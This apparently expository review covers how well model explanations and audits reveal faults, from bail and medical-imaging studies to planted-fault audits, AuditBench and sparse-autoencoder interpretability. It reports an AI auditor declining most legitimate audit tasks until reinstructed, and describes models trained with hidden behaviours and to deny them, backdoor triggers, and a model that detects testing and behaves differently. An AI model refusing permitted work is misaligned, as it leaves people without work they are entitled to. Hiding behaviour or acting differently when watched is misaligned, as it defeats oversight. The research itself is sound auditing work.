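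Nobody in any group worked out what the model was doing, but people who saw the most detail agreed with it 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the least detail. In the group with the least detail, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups.

Some of the evidence is weaker. People who saw more detail rated the model as fairer with respect to race, but the extra detail made no significant difference to ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics. The participants were also members of the public judging unfamiliar candidates, whereas a professional auditor would probably ask for figures for each group.

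Those figures would have revealed the model's discrimination immediately, since its predicted pass rate is 0% for Black men and 100% for everyone else. Its 93.7% accuracy would also have looked less impressive next to the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everybody passes. Correll and colleagues left out both comparisons on purpose, and a supplier could do the same to hide a flaw without saying anything untrue.

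Professionals can also follow a biased model. In a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians models that had been deliberately biased, along with image explanations. Clinicians became significantly less accurate when the model was biased against groups such as elderly or obese patients, according to a summary in *An Exploratory Study*, a paper about AI readings of urological images. This drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the explanations were at fault, because a wrong prediction can mislead a clinician without one. *An Exploratory Study* recommends testing a model's performance in subgroups chosen beforehand, which could reveal such a bias before any clinician relied on the model.

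### Faults that nobody has thought of

The law students already knew to worry about race and gender, but a reviewer may not know what to look for. For example, an image model might recognise a disease partly from a mark that one hospital prints on its scans. Researchers call this a spurious correlation because the mark is associated with the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it.

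Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that verifiably relied on artificial cues of this kind. They then tested three types of explanation:

- Attributions, such as heatmaps.
- Concept activations, which measure how strongly a model responds to a concept that a person has named.
- Rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

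None of the explanation methods was effective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. This is probably because a heatmap might highlight the background without showing that the blur was the reason for the model's prediction. Concept activations have a more basic limitation, because somebody has to think of the concept before testing for it.

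Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which attributions suggested that a model relied on a spurious cue when it didn't. A reviewer who acted on these would block sound models, so reviewers can't solve the problem by becoming more suspicious of odd-looking heatmaps.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown spurious cues, and it proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. It compares explanations of models that rely on a cue with explanations of models that don't, as Adebayo and colleagues did. This comparison is a sensible way to find out whether an explanation contains any trace of the fault. However, a reviewer normally has only one model and no clean version to compare it with, and so could miss even a detectable trace.

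Anyone who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can easily check by blurring the backgrounds of a few hundred images, or removing the hospital's mark, and counting how many predictions change.

### When explanations help

Explanations sometimes improve decisions, though the evidence is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

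In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both. The prediction added about 45 correct readings out of 875, and the heatmap added about seven more, which wasn't statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice or another look at the scans could account for some of the gains.

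This is less favourable to heatmaps than the study mentioned earlier, in which they helped radiologists. The two studies involved different tasks and AI systems, so they don't necessarily conflict. Together they are a reason not to assume that a heatmap will help in a new setting.

Another of the eight studies randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. One group saw counterfactuals (altered images that change the model's answer), and the other two saw LIME or another method that scores parts of the image. The counterfactual group reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction, but they weren't medical experts. More trust is also an improvement only if the model is reliable. The people who saw the most detail about the bar exam model also trusted it more.

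The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highly for understandability and trust. Such a survey can show that clinicians would be willing to use heatmaps, but not that heatmaps would improve their diagnoses.

Explanations helped most clearly in the bail experiment. Nine in ten students who saw the explanation that included race and gender refused to deploy the model, almost the same share as among students who read the model itself. That explanation contained the answer to the question the students cared about, as did the best explanations in the earlier experiment with captioned pictures of birds and frogs.

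### Why these cases don't reveal a safe level of fidelity

These cases can't show the agreement rate below which people start making bad decisions, because few of the studies report both how closely an explanation matched its model and how often people then decided wrongly. ProPublica reported a decision but no useful measure of fidelity. The review of medical imaging mostly concerns accuracy, trust and satisfaction. One likely reason for the shortage of evidence, according to Orgad and colleagues, is that researchers can publish a new explanation method without showing that it improves anyone's decisions.

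Lakkaraju and Bastani report both how often each explanation agreed with the model and how many students it misled. Agreement ranged only from 97.3% to 98.9% of cases, and within that range it didn't predict how many students were misled. The explanation with 98.2% agreement misled at least as many students as the one with 97.3%, while the one with 98.9% misled hardly anyone, because it included race and gender.

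To find a threshold, researchers would need to explain the same models at several levels of fidelity, perhaps 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and randomly assign different reviewers to each level. They would also need many more reviewers, about 200 at each level or 800 in all, to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate of wrong approvals from a 20% rate. Any threshold they found would apply only to the kind of decision and fault they tested.

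The experiment would also need to include sound models. The bail and bar exam studies each used a single model that was unfair by design, so participants could have judged correctly in both by rejecting the model without reading anything.

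## Measuring missed faults with deliberately flawed models

Researchers can measure wrong approvals and wrong rejections together by planting faults. They put a known fault into some copies of a model, mix these with unaltered models, and give them all to a reviewer who doesn't know which are which. The miss rate is the share of planted faults that the reviewer fails to report. The false alarm rate is the share of sound models in which the reviewer reports a fault.

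A fidelity score is at best indirect evidence of the miss rate, because a surrogate with an R-squared of 0.98 may contain the fault in its 90th term, where nobody notices it.

The simplest way to plant a fault is to add a formula to the model's output, which fixes the fault's size exactly. Researchers can also train a model on altered data. This is closer to how real faults arise, but the model may not learn the intended fault. Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on artificial cues, then checked whether the training had worked by adding the cue to images the model had put in another class. They counted a model as flawed only if this switched its answer to the expected class more than 85% of the time.

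### An audit of 32 stroke models

The 128-term formulas described earlier come from a study of this kind. Liu and Yang trained four types of model on data from a large stroke trial, each to predict two outcomes, which gave eight unaltered models. They then made three flawed copies of each, one for each type of fault:

- An underestimated group. The model's log-odds are 1 too low for between 6% and 13% of patients, such as women who have lost half their field of vision.
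- A reversed risk factor. For example, the model treats drowsiness as a sign that the patient will do better.
- An implausible step. The log-odds jump or drop by 1 at an arbitrary point, such as age 69.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions, with access only to the models' predictions. Its instructions described the three types of problem but didn't mention that anyone had planted faults. A program graded the replies using rules that Liu and Yang had set before the first session.

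They had also set the criteria for success in advance. The surrogates needed a mean R-squared of at least 0.95, and no more than 0.02 below that of a formula fitted by an analyst. The surrogates scored 0.976, and the analyst's formula scored 0.959. For the audit, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faults found had to lie above 50%. GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 sessions (96%), with an interval of 80% to 99%. The interval is wide because the three sessions on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 flawed models rather than 72 sessions.

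The one fault GPT-6 Astra missed was in a logistic regression that predicted death. The altered model treated visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are, as lowering the risk. This was the smallest of the eight reversed effects, originally 0.29 in log-odds, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others. The fault was probably missed because it was small, but a single miss can't show where detection starts to fail. The missed fault changed the log-odds of affected patients by 0.58 on average. In all three sessions, GPT-6 Astra found another fault that changed them by 0.63.

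Low fidelity is a less likely explanation. The surrogates matched logistic regressions best, with a mean R-squared of 0.995. They matched neural networks worst, at 0.941, yet GPT-6 Astra found all six faults in the neural networks. The surrogate for the missed case may well have included the reversed effect without the auditor recognising it as a problem.

A short program that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found all 24 faults. They knew which types of fault to search for and gave the program a list of established risk factors, which favored the program. Still, a hospital worried about a few specific faults may not need a language model to look for them.

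The auditor also reported many other problems, 1,132 in all. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them against the models, using a rule that generally required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. They had expected at most 10% to fail, but 60% did:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true of at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
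| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports were therefore trivial rather than invented, though Liu and Yang chose the three categories of failure after seeing the results. There were about 20 reports per session for the two types of model built from decision trees, whose predictions naturally move in steps, compared with 1.5 for the logistic regressions. The planted fault was listed first in 68 of the 69 sessions where it was found, which would help a reader who knew there was a fault to find.

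The faults were also large and artificial, and the auditor was told which three types to look for. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what the auditor would find without this information.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 5% of the models offered to a hospital have a serious fault, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. An auditor that finds 96% of faults gives a clean report to two faulty models and all 950 sound ones, so the chance that a model with a clean report is faulty is 2/952, or 0.2%. If the auditor finds only 80%, ten faulty models get a clean report and the chance is 10/960, or 1.0%. With p for the share of models that are faulty and m for the miss rate:

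chance of a fault after a clean report = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The 96% is Liu and Yang's estimate, and the 80% is the lower end of their interval. The hospital described earlier should approve a model only if the chance of a fault is below 1%. At 96% the chance is well below that, so the hospital can approve the model, but at 80% the chance is 1.04%, so it should refuse.

If 10% of the models were faulty, the highest tolerable miss rate would be 9%, as calculated earlier. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor meets this standard, researchers would need to test it on at least 32 flawed models with no misses, or at least 51 with one miss. Liu and Yang's test, with one miss in 24 models, is too small to show this. The calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

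False alarms make an auditor's reports of problems less informative. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 sessions on unaltered models. If an auditor reported problems in seven out of eight sound models, only about 119 of the 1,000 models would get a clean report. Those clean reports could be as trustworthy as before if false alarms were just as common in faulty models whose real fault the auditor had missed. But the other 881 models would include nearly all the faulty ones and 831 sound ones, so a model with reported problems would have just under a 6% chance of a serious fault, compared with 5% before the audit.

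A miss rate is not much use without a false alarm rate. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that an audit tool can catch every fault by flagging everything.

Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each reported problem on the model before a person reads the list. This suits reports that serve as leads, and it would remove more than half of the reported problems. Some reports on an unaltered model would still list problems, because in 6 of the 24 sessions even the first problem listed passed the check. Some of those problems may be real, since researchers can't be sure that a model trained on data from real patients has no faults besides the ones they plant.

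### How the choice of faults changes the result

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted faults in small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network should send requests that break any of four written rules to a physicist and pass the rest to automatic planning. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the rules and each network's weights but couldn't run any code. It had no simplified explanation of the networks, so the share of faults it missed reflects how well it could read the weights.

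Claude named the fault in 16 of 18 flawed networks (89%, with an interval of 67% to 97%). It found all 12 cases in which a network ignored one of the rules, and all three in which a safety threshold for the spinal cord had shifted. It found only one of the three hidden triggers. These triggers made a network pass certain bad requests when the treatment volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The 89% depends on the mix of faults. If half had been triggers, the same performance would have given a detection rate of about 67%.

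Claude did worse on the five healthy networks. It cleared two unprompted and a third only when the researchers forced it to answer, and it called that third verdict tentative. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and proposed a repair that would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this weakness more important than the detection rate, because an auditor that can't reliably say that nothing is wrong can't clear a model for use. A safety filter interrupted several of these audits, so Claude might do better under other conditions.

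In this case, the hospital wouldn't need an auditor to detect the faults. Running all 21 networks in the main test on about 400,000 requests and comparing their decisions with the written rules took 0.4 seconds, and it separated every flawed network from every healthy one. That was possible because the rules give a correct answer for every request, but no such rules exist for predicting who will survive a stroke.

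Four networks from an early trial had an unintended fault as well as the planted one. They wrongly passed about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing anatomical structure. Claude found the planted fault in all four networks but didn't report the unintended one, so counting only planted faults would give it a perfect score.

The way researchers plant a fault also matters. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each version and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many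 varied passages for the model to continue.

Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training not to confess. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which group's faults a naturally occurring fault would resemble, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of real faults an investigator would find. The benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour and the investigator must always make ten guesses.

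The benchmark builds on a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which four teams of people searched a language model for a hidden objective and three found it. With so few teams, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

Instructions can also change the result, as Liu and Yang found in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study on simulated patients. When they told GPT-6 Astra only to answer the user's request, it declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved auditing or repairing a network, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After they added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24 tasks. A hospital that changes the auditor's model, tools or instructions should therefore measure the miss rate again.

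### When people read the explanations

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. The testers saw photographs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale.

The testers firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels and one whose final layer the researchers had reset to random values, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They made little use of the heatmaps. They were less sure about a model that relied on the background of the photographs. With two types of heatmap, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a normal model. With a third type, both models had a median rating of 3.

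In separate tests, the heatmaps did highlight the background. Most testers noticed that this wasn't the area they expected, but some still recommended the model. This is worrying because people most need an explanation when the predictions look right.

The later study by Adebayo and colleagues included a similar test with 200 people, in which the researchers warned only one group about possible misleading cues. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group. In the warned group, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only from concept activations, and only for cues that were easy to see. Telling people the type of fault, as Liu and Yang did, may therefore make a review look more effective than it would be in practice.

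### An experiment to locate a threshold

The experiment described earlier, which varies only the fidelity of the explanation, would find a threshold for just one size of fault. Researchers could extend it by planting faults that shift the log-odds by 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 for a tenth of patients and explaining each flawed model with surrogates at four levels of R-squared. They could then plot the miss rate against fidelity, with one curve for each fault size. A hospital could use the curve for the smallest fault it cares about to find the fidelity at which the miss rate becomes tolerable.

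The reviewers would have to work from the surrogate alone. GPT-6 Astra used the same queries to write its surrogates and search for faults, so we can't tell from Liu and Yang's results whether a better surrogate leads to fewer misses. The researchers should also lower fidelity by removing terms from a formula, as people do to make one readable, because adding random noise might hide different faults than simplifying does.

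With 32 flawed models for each of the 16 combinations, the experiment would need 512 reviews of flawed models, plus reviews of sound models. Human experts would be expensive, but GPT-6 Astra took a median of 16 minutes per audit. At that rate, the 512 reviews would take about 140 hours of running time, and many could run at once. The results would apply to AI reviewers, so a smaller trial would have to check whether people show the same pattern.

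Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but several studies have done part of it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied fidelity by showing 200 people graphs with a highlighted region that overlapped the part that determined the answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted how a simulated AI would classify each graph and were right 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

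Accuracy fell significantly between 85% and 70% overlap and then levelled off, which suggests a threshold. The threshold's position is unclear, because the difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap could have been anything from a 15-point loss to a small gain. The participants also weren't looking for faults. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), an earlier experiment with 327 people, also varied fidelity but measured trust, which can change even when people miss the same number of faults.

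Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, varied the size of the fault. They took census data, replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, and trained a model on the result. They then trained a second program to tell from explanations whether a model's data had this fault. Its accuracy depended on both the share of ages replaced and the type of explanation:

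| Information given to the program | 5% replaced | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 81% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Generalised additive model | 59% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME | 61% | 62% | 60% | 69% |
| Predictions only | 54% | 56% | 57% | 65% |

Some of these figures are noisy, especially for SHAP and the additive model at 10%. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the fidelity of the explanations, so we can't tell from the table whether fidelity caused the differences. They also gave the task to people, 20 for each type of information. With SHAP, people were right 67% of the time on a version of the task that the program always got right. The explanations contained enough information to reveal the fault, but people often didn't use it.

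Two other papers measured how detection improves with the size of an effect, although neither involves surrogates. *CleanScore* (2026) audits whether language models do better on the published versions of test questions. With 200 items from a mathematics test, its basic analysis detected a planted ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time and a five-point advantage about half the time. A stricter rule, designed to avoid false claims, detected the ten-point advantage only 5% of the time, so finding nothing under that rule would offer almost no reassurance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a search for the kinds of question on which a language model makes more errors. In two of its three settings, the search became 80% reliable only when the error rate on those questions was 36 or 37 points higher than on the rest.

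The earlier study by Liu and Yang comes closest to the full experiment, because they planted relationships at full and half strength and the fidelity of the surrogates happened to vary widely. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, its surrogates had an R-squared of 0.88 to 0.98 and included the planted relationship in all 39 sessions. Without calculations, on networks of 3,457 weights, its surrogates for one type of relationship had an R-squared of 0.33 to 0.39 and included it in one session out of three. Yet on networks of 353 weights, also without calculations, some surrogates had an R-squared as low as 0.41 and still included the relationship every time. This is some evidence against using a single cut-off for R-squared.

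Liu and Yang counted a success when the surrogate reproduced at least half of the relationship's strength, whether or not a reader would have noticed it. They tested half-strength relationships only on the 353-weight networks, where GPT-6 Astra missed nothing at either strength. Repeating that test on the larger networks, with a separate reviewer reading each surrogate, would be a low-effort first version of the full experiment.

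## Explanations of large language models in release decisions

A 42-term formula can imitate a stroke model because the model turns a fixed list of patient details into a single risk. A large language model accepts almost any text and gives a probability for every possible next token, so no formula of readable length could imitate it. Researchers instead try to make its activations readable, which are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text.

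### How a sparse autoencoder works

Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each layer represents every token of the text by 4,096 numbers. Reading them directly is little use, because a single number often responds to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates them into more readable features. The version that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, used for this model works in three steps:

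1. An encoder converts the 4,096 numbers into scores for 131,072 features.
2. The autoencoder keeps the 64 highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the 4,096 numbers. Each feature has its own list of 4,096 numbers, which the decoder multiplies by the feature's score and adds to the others.

Researchers train an autoencoder to rebuild the activations as accurately as possible from only a few features. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly or the words it makes more likely. One of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's prompts contains the premises that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira is a violinist, and it ends with "Therefore, Mira is not completely". On this prompt, a strongly active feature at layer 24 makes the words "silent", "silence" and "quiet" more likely.

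The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals. To measure how much this matters, researchers feed them into the remaining layers and compare the resulting predictions with the original model's. The model with rebuilt activations is a replacement model like Anthropic's, described earlier, except that Anthropic's uses transcoders instead of autoencoders. A transcoder approximates the calculation that part of a layer performs, while an autoencoder only reconstructs the activations at one point.

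### Measuring the match

Researchers commonly use three measures of fidelity for replacement models:

- Top-token agreement is the share of cases in which both models rank the same next token first.
- Divergence compares all the probabilities. If the original gives a token probability p and the replacement gives it q, the divergence is Σ p × log₂(p/q) over all tokens, measured in bits. Identical predictions score 0.
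- Added loss concerns only the token that actually comes next. A model's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token, so halving the probability adds one bit. The added loss is the replacement's loss minus the original's.

Suppose the original gives "silent" 80% and "quiet" 20%, while the replacement gives them 55% and 45%. Both rank "silent" first, so they agree, and the divergence is 0.20 bits. If the next word is "silent", the added loss is 0.54 bits. If it is "quiet", the replacement's prediction happens to be better, and the added loss is −1.17 bits. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel in the average, as they can in a parity gap. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal avoid this cancellation by ignoring the sign of the difference for each passage.

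They tested Llama-3-8B on ordinary web text, inserting an autoencoder at one layer at a time. The original's loss was 5.3 bits.

| Layer with the autoencoder | Top-token agreement | Divergence (bits) | Replacement's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| 8 | 0.0% | 11.1 | 15.2 |
| 12 | 14.7% | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| 16 | 18.1% | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 36.2% | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 3.0 | 7.9 |
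| 28 | 49.6% | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 1.1 | 6.2 |

An error at an early layer has more layers in which to grow, but this is only part of the explanation. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the two versions immediately after the swap, the early layers already matched less well than the late ones. The test may also have lowered the results for some layers, because it kept only the top 64 features even if an autoencoder had been trained to use a different rule. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer mattered much less.

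The poor match at early layers limits what a reviewer can learn about how a model reached an answer, because the model may have done much of the relevant computation by layer 30.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% top-token agreement for a replacement model of Qwen-3 0.6B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is much higher than Anthropic's 50%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic's covers only prompts on which the original model was fairly unsure of its answer.

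Reproducing a layer's output more accurately doesn't always bring the predictions closer to the original model's. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active of a model's own neurons in each layer and added a simple trained correction. This reproduced the layers' outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but its predictions diverged less from the original model's. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they trained the correction partly to reduce that divergence. Still, a supplier who reports only reconstruction accuracy leaves out the divergence in predictions, which is the more useful figure.

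### A mathematical guarantee and its limits

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also offer a certificate, which is a guaranteed upper limit on the original model's average loss, calculated through the replacement. They first run the autoencoder on a calibration text and list every feature that appears. They call this list the pool. For Llama-3-8B, the limit is then

original's loss ≤ loss of a replacement restricted to the pool + reconstruction gap + 17 × share of passages that need a feature outside the pool

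The reconstruction gap is the average difference in loss between the original and the unrestricted replacement, ignoring its sign. The 17 is the largest possible difference in bits on any passage. (To make sure there is a maximum, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal blend every prediction half and half with a uniform guess, so that no token has a probability of zero.)

At layer 30, the three terms are 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 = 7.17 bits. An allowance for sampling error, based on 10,000 test passages, raises the limit to 7.9. The results for all three models they tested were:

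| Model | Original's loss | Restricted replacement's loss | Certified limit | Loss from uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 17.0 |

These results, which used 2.24 million tokens of calibration text, can change substantially with the amount of text. With an eighth as many tokens, a quarter of Llama-3-8B's test passages needed a feature outside the pool, and the limit rose from 7.9 to 12.1 bits.

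Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate "non-vacuous" if the limit is below the loss from uniform guessing. This is a very low standard, because uniform guessing gives each of Llama-3-8B's roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability. With enough test data, the limit at layer 20 is about 12.5 bits, which meets the standard, but the replacement model at that layer agreed with the original on only 36% of tokens. Layers 4 to 16 fail to meet it however much data the tester collects.

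The certificate is also an indirect way to learn about the original model's loss, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge. Testing the original directly on the same 10,000 passages guarantees a loss of at most 5.5 bits. The certificate is worthwhile only as a test of the autoencoder. Even then, the reconstruction gap is more informative than a pass or fail, since it ranges from 0.9 bits at layer 30 to 10.4 bits at layer 4.

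The certificate's main weakness for a release decision is that it concerns average loss. If a model behaved deceptively on one passage in 100,000, and the replacement got all of those passages as wrong as possible, the reconstruction gap would rise by at most 17/100,000, or 0.00017 bits. The certificate also does not show whether the two models reach their predictions in the same way. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that they certify only predictive behaviour, not the meaning of individual features or their role in causing an answer.

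### When a search finds nothing

Researchers may find no circuit that produces deception in a replacement model even though the original model has one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' inner workings, calls this the proxy fidelity problem (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Two networks can give the same outputs by different internal steps, so a mechanism in one may be missing from the other.

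The missing circuit could lie in the part of the computation that the features don't capture. In Anthropic's replacement model, about 61% of the prompt's influence on the answer passed only through features. The rest passed at some point through the leftover error, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues then removed about nine in ten components to make the diagrams manageable, which loses roughly another fifth of the explained behaviour.

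These gaps can be largest on the prompts that reviewers most care about. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for malware in a request written in scrambled capitals, and the model refused. The diagram for the scrambled words was almost entirely leftover error, so they couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. Their diagrams also don't explain why a model attends to one word instead of another. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the diagram showed that the model picked the option marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

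Training can also make a replacement model omit a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The type of transcoder that Anthropic uses could turn a chain of several steps into direct links from input to output, and the usual penalty for using many features encouraged this. A language model might, for example, first detect whether it is being tested and then refuse or answer a request depending on the result. A transcoder that skipped the middle step might link words in the prompt directly to the refusal. A reviewer would then see the correct behaviour but miss the test detection, which is the most worrying part of the mechanism. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

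Some features may depend more on the transcoder's training run than on the model being explained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders more than once on the same layer, starting from different random values. Only 9,800 of about 32,000 features had a close match in another run. Features that closely matched one of the model's own neurons usually reappeared, while the others varied more. Features can also fail on a new kind of text. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers had identified in chat conversations but that didn't carry over when the same model read ordinary web pages.

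Mao and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to interpret a negative result. They examined models that store facts from a conversation and use them later. In Qwen-3 0.6B, they looked for features that help the model extract facts or use them to answer questions, and disabled the ten most promising for each task. This had no more detectable effect than disabling random features. Yet the model answered 34% of questions correctly, so it had some mechanism for these tasks, which the researchers did not find even though their replacement model had 98.7% agreement with the original.

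Fact extraction may be spread over more than ten features. In the larger Qwen-3 8B, disabling the top ten features for extracting facts changed the probability of the model's answer by 22 percentage points more than disabling random ones. With the top 100, the difference was 36 points. Mao and colleagues define "no detectable signal" as no detectable effect within the part of the model they traced, which leaves out changes in attention.

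Barez and colleagues recommend similarly precise wording for safety claims. Researchers should write that they found no deception circuit among, for example, the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. This wording is more honest, but it doesn't give the reviewer a reason to approve the model. Nobody has an error multiplier for mechanisms, as there is for the parity gap. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for a theory that would limit how much the internal workings of two models can differ when one reconstructs the other to a given accuracy.

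### Findings that researchers can confirm

If researchers find a suspicious circuit in the replacement model, they can weaken or strengthen the relevant features in the original model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The replacement model's overall fidelity then matters much less, because they used it only to choose what to test.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their diagrams predict such effects. For pairs of features, they disabled the first feature in the original model and compared the effect on the second with the influence shown in the diagram. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the diagrams put the effects in exactly the right order. The diagrams are therefore useful for finding links to investigate, but a reviewer should still test any link that matters to the decision.

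The predictions also get worse further from the change. One layer after a change, its effects in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew with each layer, and by the end the predicted size of an effect could be badly wrong. Researchers can test a chain of several steps more reliably by checking each link separately.

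A successful intervention doesn't prove that the feature's label is right. Lee and colleagues note that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and that several different features can appear to control the same behaviour. A feature labelled "deception" might instead respond to fiction or role play. As with the translation neuron described earlier, researchers would need prompts that separate deception from fiction and role play.

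Reviewers who know what they are looking for can use a probe instead of a replacement model. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the original model's activations to predict whether, for example, the model is lying. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 research that used activations to detect models in which researchers had planted hidden bad behaviour. Because the researchers had planted it, they could count the cases the detector missed, but bad behaviour that arises naturally may be harder to detect.

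### Using an open model to explain a closed one

All these methods require access to the model's internals, which most outside reviewers of commercial models don't have. Reviewers could instead study an open model and hope that the closed one works similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Unlike the credit tree, the open models were not built to imitate the models they stood in for.

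In the main test, each model read a short passage and answered a true-or-false question about it. Chlenski and colleagues recorded the log-odds of "true", then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. They used the R-squared of a straight-line fit to measure agreement between each pair of models.

| Questions included | Median agreement on predictions | Median agreement on the effects of removing sentences |
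|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "true" and both models got it right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is "false" and both models got it right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Across all the questions, the models agreed much more on answers than on which sentences influenced those answers. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on the effects of removal fell to 0.17. A reviewer who chose an open model because its answers matched another model's would therefore have little assurance that both relied on the same evidence.

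The gap in the first row is partly misleading. Any two competent models will lean towards "true" when the answer is true and "false" when it is false, which raises their agreement on predictions even if their finer judgments are unrelated. The other rows remove most of that effect, and the gap then nearly disappears or reverses. The results therefore show that agreement on answers is a poor substitute for testing agreement on reasons, but not that models generally agree less on reasons than on answers.

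Similar internals were no better a guide. Attention in the open models fell on much the same parts of the text (median agreement 0.90), but attention in one model explained almost none of the effects of removing sentences in another (0.002).

An open model can still help explain a closed model's answers on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage had most influenced the answer given by GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. In the third of cases where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for chance. In the other two-thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the cases where its explanation was reliable.

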